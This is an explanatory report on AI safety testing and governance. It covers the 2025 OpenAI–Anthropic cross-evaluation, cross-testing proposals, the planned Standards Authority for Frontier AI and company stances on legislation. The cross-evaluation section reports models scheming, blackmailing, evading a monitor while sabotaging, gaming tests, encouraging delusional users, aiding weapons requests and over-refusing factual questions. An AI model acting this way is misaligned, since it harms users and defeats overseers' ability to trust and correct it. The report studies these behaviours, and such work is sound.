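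FAR.AI has tried a more demanding approach. Along with its leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that at least some developers already use in their products. A company would have to install these defences to meet the standard, whereas it could rate every jailbreak accurately on the Forum's scale and still leave its model poorly protected.

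## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for faults and published the results. Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, by contrast, each company chooses which of its faults to disclose to its rivals. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a contract for further tests, but neither has announced that they signed it.

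### The exercise in the summer of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran some of its in-house tests on four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On 27 August, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published a parallel report.

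Both companies tested each other's models through the developer API rather than the ChatGPT or Claude apps. For these tests, each also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models and can block dangerous requests or answers. The results therefore show how the models would behave with fewer protections, which is useful for finding faults but overstates the danger to the public.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
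|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Main method | One copy of Claude improvises long conversations with the model, and another scores them | Prepared prompts, many with automatic scoring, and 13 simulated tasks |
| Main source of bias | Most tests used a text format for tools that Anthropic had designed for Claude | Testers had developed many of the prompts and tasks to defeat OpenAI's own models |

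Anthropic could not read the private reasoning that o3 and o4-mini write before they answer, so it had to leave out the tests that depend on it. OpenAI, however, could read Claude's reasoning and quoted passages from it.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's worst results concerned misuse. When their system prompts encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked for drug recipes, bomb instructions or advice on planning terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough. In one conversation GPT-4.1 explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things, but it often gave less help and needed a more elaborate pretext.

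Anthropic's report also found problems with Anthropic's own models. On most of its tests, o3 often did as well as or better than Claude. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, and the most serious form, encouraging users who seemed delusional, was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3 played along with a simulated cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them. Claude Opus 4 was also somewhat more likely than the other models to report supposed wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative.

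In another test, a model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps and could have put o3 and o4-mini at a particular disadvantage. The tool format also caused problems in the main audit, where GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of conversations.

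OpenAI criticized Claude for refusing to answer too often. The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the time on factual questions without web access. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers to questions about real people, but it also made up more information. In a second test, which used short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Refusing more often therefore reduced Claude's errors but did not make the answers it gave more reliable.

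The Claude models followed their instructions very well. Both scored a perfect 1.000 at protecting a password from users who tried to extract it, as did o3, and they slightly outperformed o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions. The second result may overstate their performance, because people attacking OpenAI's models wrote the prompts, which may not target Claude's weak points.

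OpenAI tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that the automatic grader had caused most of the difference. For example, one prompt asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 passed by refusing, but the grader failed Opus 4 for listing lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Claude's one real weakness was answering harmful questions that users rephrased as questions about the past.

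OpenAI designed its scheming tests with the non-profit Apollo Research and ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then had a strong reason to break the promise. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did comparatively badly. Anthropic ran a separate blackmail scenario, in which o3 chose blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with Claude's.

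These results all concern models from 2025, which both companies have since replaced several times. The most damaging findings were partly out of date even when the reports came out. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and described the new model's improvements in its report. Anthropic mentioned that Claude Opus 4.1 had made progress on misuse. Customers worried by the results for GPT-4.1 could already buy its successor, so publishing the findings probably lost OpenAI few sales.

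Neither company appears to have published a second round of tests. OpenAI found the exercise straightforward to run and suggested that more standardised tools would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected such efforts to remain "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio" because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. It preferred to publish its test materials so that anyone could use them. Two months later, Anthropic published an independent review by METR, an outside non-profit, alongside its own assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

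### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's commercial access

Between the tests and the reports, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in a dispute over ordinary use of Claude, Wired reported on 1 August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. It promised to keep access open for benchmarking (comparing models' performance) and safety evaluations. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and said that its own API remained available to Anthropic.

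Safety testing continued despite a commercial dispute, which suggests that both companies valued it or at least did not want to be seen blocking it. But safety testing is hard to separate from competitive research. A test of how well Claude writes code can reveal a security risk, and it can also show OpenAI what its next model has to beat. Without a contract, the company that owns the model decides which kind of test it is and can withdraw access if it disagrees with the tester. This may be one reason the two companies later negotiated a binding agreement, though neither has explained why.

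### The draft agreement of 2026

The Information reported on the negotiations on 21 September 2026. Its report relied on one person with knowledge of the talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, and both companies declined to comment.

Other outlets then gave conflicting accounts of the deal's status. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as ongoing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, added that the details might change. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on an investor site that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, citing a podcast's summary of the coverage. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reported that it was unclear whether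 the companies had finalised the deal before OpenAI's security incidents.

AzerNEWS's version is the safest. The Information used the past tense in its headline and placed the idea in the "recent past", so Mint and Rai were probably wrong to describe the negotiations as ongoing. Only the podcast supports the claim that the companies dropped the deal. However, both companies announced agreements with independent evaluators that autumn, and a contract with each other would have been an obvious thing to mention, so it is more likely than not that they never signed one.

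Each of the reported terms protects trade secrets, and each has a price in safety.

A company can sue a rival that breaks a binding contract, which makes it safer to let the rival's engineers probe a model with relaxed filters. A contract would also make access harder to withdraw in a dispute like the one over Claude Code. But lawyers have to settle in advance what a tester may do, while useful testing often means following up something unexpected. None of the press accounts mentions a duty to publish the findings or fix the faults. If the contract contained neither duty, it could have produced less public information than the 2025 exercise.

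OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's commercial models. This limit protects unreleased products, but it also prevents testing before launch, when findings matter most. At that stage, a developer can still delay the model, retrain it or decide not to sell it. After launch, customers depend on the model, and anyone who wanted to misuse it has had time to try.

Testing a released model can still help, because the owner of a closed model can tighten its filters, withdraw it or use the findings to train the next one. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the draft in the spring, it would not have given Anthropic the right to test those models.

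Neither company could have kept the other's data, which guards against distillation, though that risk was probably small in safety tests. Anthropic's main audit in 2025 drew on about 26,000 replies from the tested model, from about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each and 250 with 40 each. Many of the replies answered strange scenarios about sabotage or delusions, which would make them poor training material for a commercial product.

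Deleting the data would be a greater loss for safety. If "data" includes the models' answers, a tester could not compare a new model's behavior with old conversations, or recheck those conversations when someone finds a grading error. OpenAI discovered its jailbreak grader's mistakes by reading the answers. A tester that had kept only the scores would have gone on believing that Claude was less resistant to jailbreaks than it was. The companies could compromise by leaving the conversations with an independent body they both trust.

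### Musk's proposal for review before release

Elon Musk proposed going further in a July 2026 interview with The Economist. He suggested that the leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give competitors time to assess major new models before release. According to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*, he thought rivals were better placed than governments to spot technical risks. He said the government should step in if a company failed to deal with a serious concern, which Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* describes as a last resort. Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so he was not reacting to that news.

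Musk returned to the idea at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September. He named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies, and said that each should let its competitors run a set of automated tests (a test harness) on its models. He said this would be imperfect but far more likely to find problems than having each company evaluate its own models. His rivals had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

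Musk also pointed to liability as a means of enforcement, saying that if a company released a model after a rival had warned it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this would make a voluntary scheme unstable, because only the companies that joined would build up a written record of known risks. The argument has some merit, but staying out gives a company little protection. California sued OpenAI over its agents in November without needing a rival's report.

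The plan also has practical problems. With eight or nine companies taking part, a developer would have to show each unreleased model to seven or eight competitors. American developers accuse Chinese developers of copying their models and so are unlikely to give them early access, although Musk thought that China would probably agree, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. Testing may not delay releases much, because the White House already asks developers for access up to 30 days before release, and rivals could test during the same period.

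Musk could benefit, since a company that trails its competitors would learn a lot from seeing their next models. But xAI would probably also receive some of the worst reviews, which makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to gain an advantage. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

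### Rivals or independent testers

Rival developers are arguably more skilled testers than independent organizations. They build similar models, know the common failures and have private tests that nobody else has tried. OpenAI noted that Anthropic's tests covered subjects it would not have prioritized itself, such as whistleblowing. But rivals know less about each other's models than about their own, as the errors with Anthropic's tool format showed. Independent testers also have expertise, and some were involved in the 2025 exercise. Apollo Research helped design OpenAI's scheming tests, and its employee Marius Hobbhahn helped arrange the exchange.

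The 2025 reports contain little sign that the two companies went easy on each other. Anthropic published the anthrax example, and OpenAI highlighted Claude's refusals. However, the companies exchanged results before publication, and outsiders cannot know whether either one softened its report.

Independent testers also have reason to be lenient, because they depend on the developers. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies dispute parts of that account. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones.

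Independent testers' clearest advantage is access to secret material. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four of them access to internal material such as training checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model. Apollo will see some models before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The draft contract with Anthropic would have allowed none of this. OpenAI is therefore willing to let outsiders test unreleased models if they do not compete with it. According to NIST, it had already let the American and British government institutes test its o1 model and share their findings with it before the model's release in December 2024.

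Using independent evaluators does not entirely remove the risk of leaks. According to The Indian Express, the companies feared that evaluators' staff could carry secrets to a rival, and one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare developers using inside access. When the tester is itself a rival, any secrets it learns have already reached a competitor. Nuclear utilities, which inspect each other's plants, face much less of this risk.

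Readers can trust Anthropic's statement that o3 often matched or beat Claude, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make it. A rival's criticism calls for more caution, even if it is accurate. When an evaluator relies on the developer for access, its favourable findings need more scrutiny. In both cases, publishing the conversations behind the scores would help readers check the findings.

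Independent testers can also cover more of the industry when models are already on sale. Gray Swan compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Chinese developers, whereas a contract between two companies covers only their own. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia. It would usually lack access to models with relaxed filters, which OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other.

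Developers could also have rivals write the tests and an independent body run them on unreleased models. A developer would then benefit from its competitors' knowledge of how models fail without showing them its next product. The independent body would have to read the models' answers as well as the automatic scores, and keep some of the tests secret so that a developer could not train its model to pass them. Anthropic has published several of its tests for others to use, but a developer can study a published test before its model is tested on it.

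## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

If rival developers are to write tests for one another's unreleased models, someone independent has to run them. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body that might do this, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The plan grew out of a proposal for a regulator backed by the US government. Over the summer the plan lost its government role, and with it the legal power to keep unsafe models off the market.

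### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets.

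In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the body set thresholds on benchmarks. Any model above them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would hand it over for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, and for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. At first, the developers would help write the tests, and the body would renew them perhaps every quarter. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

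Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, Hassabis wanted developers to have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the US. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

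At that final stage, developers would give up the right to decide alone when a model ships, a bigger concession than any other form of shared testing requires. But by July the government had already taken some of that right away. Axios reported that after the June order against its models, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. A review of up to 30 days might take longer than Anthropic's negotiations did, but a developer could plan for it and prepare the launch during it. Commercial interest alone could therefore explain why companies in that position supported Hassabis's plan.

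Hassabis wanted to update the thresholds as models improve. If they rise with the frontier, a model that needs testing in 2026 could be exempt two years later, even though it could still do the same harm.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under a single system led by the US. They differed mainly on who should hold the authority. Amodei wanted a government agency that could block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis wanted a private body under government supervision.

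### The Treasury's version and its opponents

Within days the administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Bessent was partly concerned about banks, which feared attacks by AI systems, and the plan would have let both Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set the standards. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's version.

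The federal plan did not make clear which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do. The SEC was also an odd choice of supervisor, since it regulates securities and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

In mid-August officials presented the plan to President Trump, and separately to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump then called Mark Zuckerberg. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, a senior White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the idea, while another person said he had asked only for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. Hassabis's review could take up to 30 days, and in an essay that month Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership"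 over China.

Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk all spoke to Trump about the industry-funded regulator and stalled it, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Nvidia's interest is fairly plain, because anything that slows AI development could reduce demand for its chips. Musk's opposition is harder to explain, because he had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July, and in September he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace and suggested that rivals review one another's models. He may have objected to this particular regulator rather than to outside testing in general.

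By then officials had drafted an executive order. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, the draft called for a self-regulatory organisation covering the companies that make state-of-the-art models. Such a body lets an industry set and enforce rules on its own members, usually under a government agency. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. This fits the reports of lobbying, since Trump's advisers were divided.

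Something similar had happened in May, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have subjected models to an extended government review. Trump later signed a slimmed-down version that asks developers to share their models voluntarily. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that most of the large developers were already sharing models with CAISI, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

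Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, noted in early September that every binding review proposed in Washington had been replaced by a voluntary one. Both regulators still under consideration would have been run by the industry, so the government was deciding how closely to supervise the industry's own body. It ended up not supervising one.

### Going ahead without the government

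After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, 李 reported. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. They may have preferred a weak regulator to a strict one, but the evidence does not suggest they set out to avoid the government.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the talks had been going on for several weeks, according to Claims Journal, so they must have begun before Amodei published his appeal for a slower pace on 12 September. The essay probably added urgency. On 24 September The Information reported the plan to launch SAFA without government oversight.

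There is a case for keeping the government at a distance. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing, which a regulator under White House control would not provide. Trump had said that week that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Critics later worried about political pressure on CAISI, which strengthens Gadinis's argument. However, a body free of White House control is not necessarily independent of the companies that pay for it.

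### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the working group planned four tasks for SAFA. None of them includes the power to stop a release.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, with common testing standards. Evaluators now negotiate access with each developer, and two evaluators may test for the same danger in different ways. A common standard could make their results comparable. It could also settle how much time testers get and whether they can test the model without its safety filters, both of which developers now control.

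The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. During 2026, developers disclosed intrusions by their agents at different times and in varying detail. The rules would be most useful if they set a deadline and required some public disclosure. If companies reported only to SAFA, the rules would add little to the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange of threat information.

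The authority would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. In September, for example, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and a standard could specify which systems and documents that covers. This work may prove valuable because broad promises are hard to check.

Finally, SAFA would certify auditors. The threat of losing certification could give auditors a reason to be strict with the developers that hire them. But the developers would also fund SAFA, so it would need enough independence to support a strict auditor that embarrassed one of them.

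### What the planners had not decided

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its existing evaluations. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's technical expertise.

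SAFA and CAISI could divide the work by what each does best. CAISI, as a government office, can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, which a private body would have trouble obtaining. SAFA, with industry money, could buy computing power and pay engineers salaries closer to what developers offer. But if both ran their own tests, a developer could cite a good result from SAFA and skip CAISI's tests, since neither set would be compulsory. The two would at least need to agree on which tests count.

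Testing would also give SAFA early access to every developer's models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned that a body with such access would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. The tests might produce findings that the government wanted to classify, which has never happened to FINRA. SAFA would avoid most of these dangers if it only wrote standards and certified other organisations to do the tests, but it would then know less about the models.

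Membership was another open question. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, so Meta and the open-weight developers left out of the first round could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Without a law or a contract, a private body could only publish an opinion about a company that had never joined, and 李 does not explain how SAFA would apply its standards to such a company.

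The plan also did not specify what would happen to a company that failed a test. The company could face anything from a private letter to a public warning or a delay, and these would have very different effects. Managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, for example, ignored private criticism for years.

The selection of leaders was still under way. Candidates for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI policy; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 cautioned that the companies had not formally contacted everyone on the list. A mixture of Republicans and Democrats would help the body survive a change of government.

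The possible scientific advisers know the subject well but have ties to those they would oversee. Beth Barnes founded METR, which evaluates the developers' models and might need a certificate from SAFA. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Few people have the right expertise without such ties, so SAFA would probably need strict rules on who takes part in which decisions.

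### The position in December 2026

SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Some news aggregators have claimed that it formally began work in October, but neither the three companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this. No chief executive appointment has been confirmed either. The planners had given themselves until early 2027, but Hassabis's hope of a working body before the end of 2026 looked unlikely to be met.

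Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, and in December he was chair of Google DeepMind and promising to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The change gives him more time to argue for a standards body but probably less control over what Google does with its models.

Meanwhile, under the White House accord, the six signatories are to hire external auditors in December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Unless SAFA starts work quickly, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone can certify those auditors. Changing an auditor later, or asking it to meet a new standard, would be harder than requiring certification from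 the start.

### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA's authority comes from federal securities law, which allows the SEC to register an association of brokers that disciplines its own members. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules.

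| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal in its final stage | SAFA as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Federal securities law | A federal requirement to pass the tests | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade for the public | Any developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Consequence of failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No release in the US | Undecided |
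| Agency above it | The SEC | The federal government, with no agency named | None |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Independent majority, with open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Testing products before sale | Rarely | Yes | Undecided |

Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because firms legally need membership to do business. If SAFA expelled Anthropic, Anthropic could still legally sell Claude, though its reputation would suffer and some large customers might object. SAFA's penalties would be closer to those of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which expelled nobody for poor performance in its first decade.

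The number of members also matters. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, which help to fund it, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. It can expel one of them without losing much revenue. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of SAFA's costs, SAFA would lose much of its budget and credibility if any one of them left, so each would have a strong bargaining position in any dispute over its own models.

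FINRA is also a poor guide to testing, because it mainly supervises how brokers behave and has little to do with approving new investments before firms sell them. A body that examined every frontier model before release would work more like the FAA. The part of FINRA worth copying is its legal backing, which the stalled executive order might have given SAFA.

FINRA's arrangements still leave room for conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compared industry-funded AI evaluators with credit-rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also warned that public board members can develop conflicts of interest. It recommended that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. Hassabis's plan, in which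 the industry provides most of the funds, would need to change to follow this recommendation, perhaps by giving the standard-writers a separate budget.

### The cartel objection and open-weight developers

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but complained about who writes them, who takes part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

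A cartel usually means a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Nobody has reported that SAFA would do any of these things, but a standard can hurt smaller competitors without a secret deal. If meeting the standard cost a developer $20 million a year in staff, computing and fees, that would be 0.1 per cent of income for a company earning $20 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $200 million.

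Hassabis's proposal deals with this cost by exempting models below the frontier, but the exemption also puts their developers at a disadvantage. He expected the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, and he told Axios that being tested would show that a company mattered. A bank or a government department might then start to ask suppliers for proof that SAFA had tested their models. If Cohere's models fell below the threshold, it would be exempt from testing but unable to provide that proof. SAFA could avoid this by letting smaller developers volunteer for a cheaper version of the tests.

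Developers of open-weight models have another reason to worry about SAFA's standards. Cohere publishes the weights of some of its models, and its co-founder Nick Frosst has argued that the people who use the technology should control it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. If the standards assumed that every developer could block customers or withdraw its model, no open-weight model could comply, however carefully its developer had tested it. But a standard that ignored the difference between open and closed models would be too weak.

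The organisers of SAFA are not united against open weights. Microsoft organised an open letter supporting them, dated 24 July, that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Google signed as well. Anthropic did not, although Amodei agreed that open-weight models widen access and strengthen competition. Two of SAFA's three organisers therefore have a public commitment that would make rules against open release awkward to write.

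At a conference on 15 September, Altman said that it was good for the industry to coordinate and make sure it had enough time to develop AI safely, and that people get scared when they suspect some companies might not do the right thing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Lehane compared the effort to airlines helping one another on safety. These arguments for cooperation leave open Gomez's question about who writes the rules. Hassabis came closer to an answer in July, when he proposed open-source representatives on the board and membership for any organisation whose models met the benchmarks. It is not clear that SAFA has kept either idea.

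Gomez also has a commercial interest, since a smaller developer gains when customers distrust the large ones. His accusation would be much stronger if SAFA charged high fees, let only its founders vote on standards, or set thresholds that covered competitors' models but not its founders'. Under the reported plan, the founders' models would be assessed first.

Other critics think that SAFA would be too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, also criticised the idea of laboratories policing themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. Both criticisms could be right, because SAFA could burden small competitors and still be unable to discipline its founders.

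### Why three companies moved without the rest of the Forum

All three organisers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, as do Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. 李 reports that the planners wanted a body that had more power to put standards into effect and could take part in testing directly.

Meta's opposition is the clearest reason for not using the Forum. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. The Forum's rules for voting on such a change are not public, but a body that needed Meta's agreement would probably have produced a much weaker plan. Meta is like the costly third member in the payoff example, and the others can go ahead without it.

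Meta does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon were missing. Nadella had praised Hassabis's recommendations, and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test its models. The three companies may have wanted a small group that could act quickly, or Microsoft and Amazon may have preferred to wait, since both earn much of their AI income from renting out computers and selling other companies' models. The White House request may be a better explanation, because it went only to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

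The Forum would also have needed rebuilding. It has its members' employees on its board and a small budget, so it would have struggled to present itself as an independent judge or to pay for large-scale tests. A new body can recruit a well-known chief executive and outside board members from the start.

A less flattering explanation is that SAFA is a response to public concern. One person who had worked on the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation for that reason, and that it may not solve the problems of governing AI, 李 reports. SAFA was taking shape in the same weeks as the Hugging Face investigations and the resignations of worried researchers, which fits this explanation but would fit a sincere response to those events just as well. A better test is whether SAFA ever publishes a result that delays one of its founders' products.

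The organisers have not treated SAFA as a substitute for legislation. On the day OpenAI confirmed the talks, Lehane also said the company would support bipartisan proposals in Congress on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through".

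## Developers divided over AI legislation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can plan a standards body together without agreeing on any bill, and the Frontier Model Forum does not lobby. The developers therefore act separately when legislators consider rules on safety testing. They write their own letters, let trade associations speak for them, or fund election campaigns, sometimes on opposite sides of the same race.

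### What each company has said

California state senator Scott Wiener made the first serious American attempt to require testing by law. His SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause mass harm, be able to shut them down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit.

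In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 as closely related laws. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies verify developers' safety and given verified developers some protection in lawsuits. Signing the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks for testing of the most powerful models, generally with outside evaluators.

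| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Benefits likely outweigh costs | Opposed | Objected | Objected | – | Musk: should probably pass |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Wanted federal or EU commitments to count instead | – | A step towards balanced rules | – | – |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed, but wants a federal law | Welcomed, but wants a federal law | – | – | – | – |
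| SB 315 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SB 813 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU code (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Circulated its own draft | Backed its sponsors' federal framework | – | – | – | – |

A company marked with a dash may still have had a position. The table therefore supports firmer conclusions about Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta than about the other three companies.

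Anthropic supported SB 1047 late, after Wiener accepted several changes it had asked for. One change stopped the state's attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a disaster had happened. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued in a letter that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier safety, and Meta warned that the bill would discourage open release.

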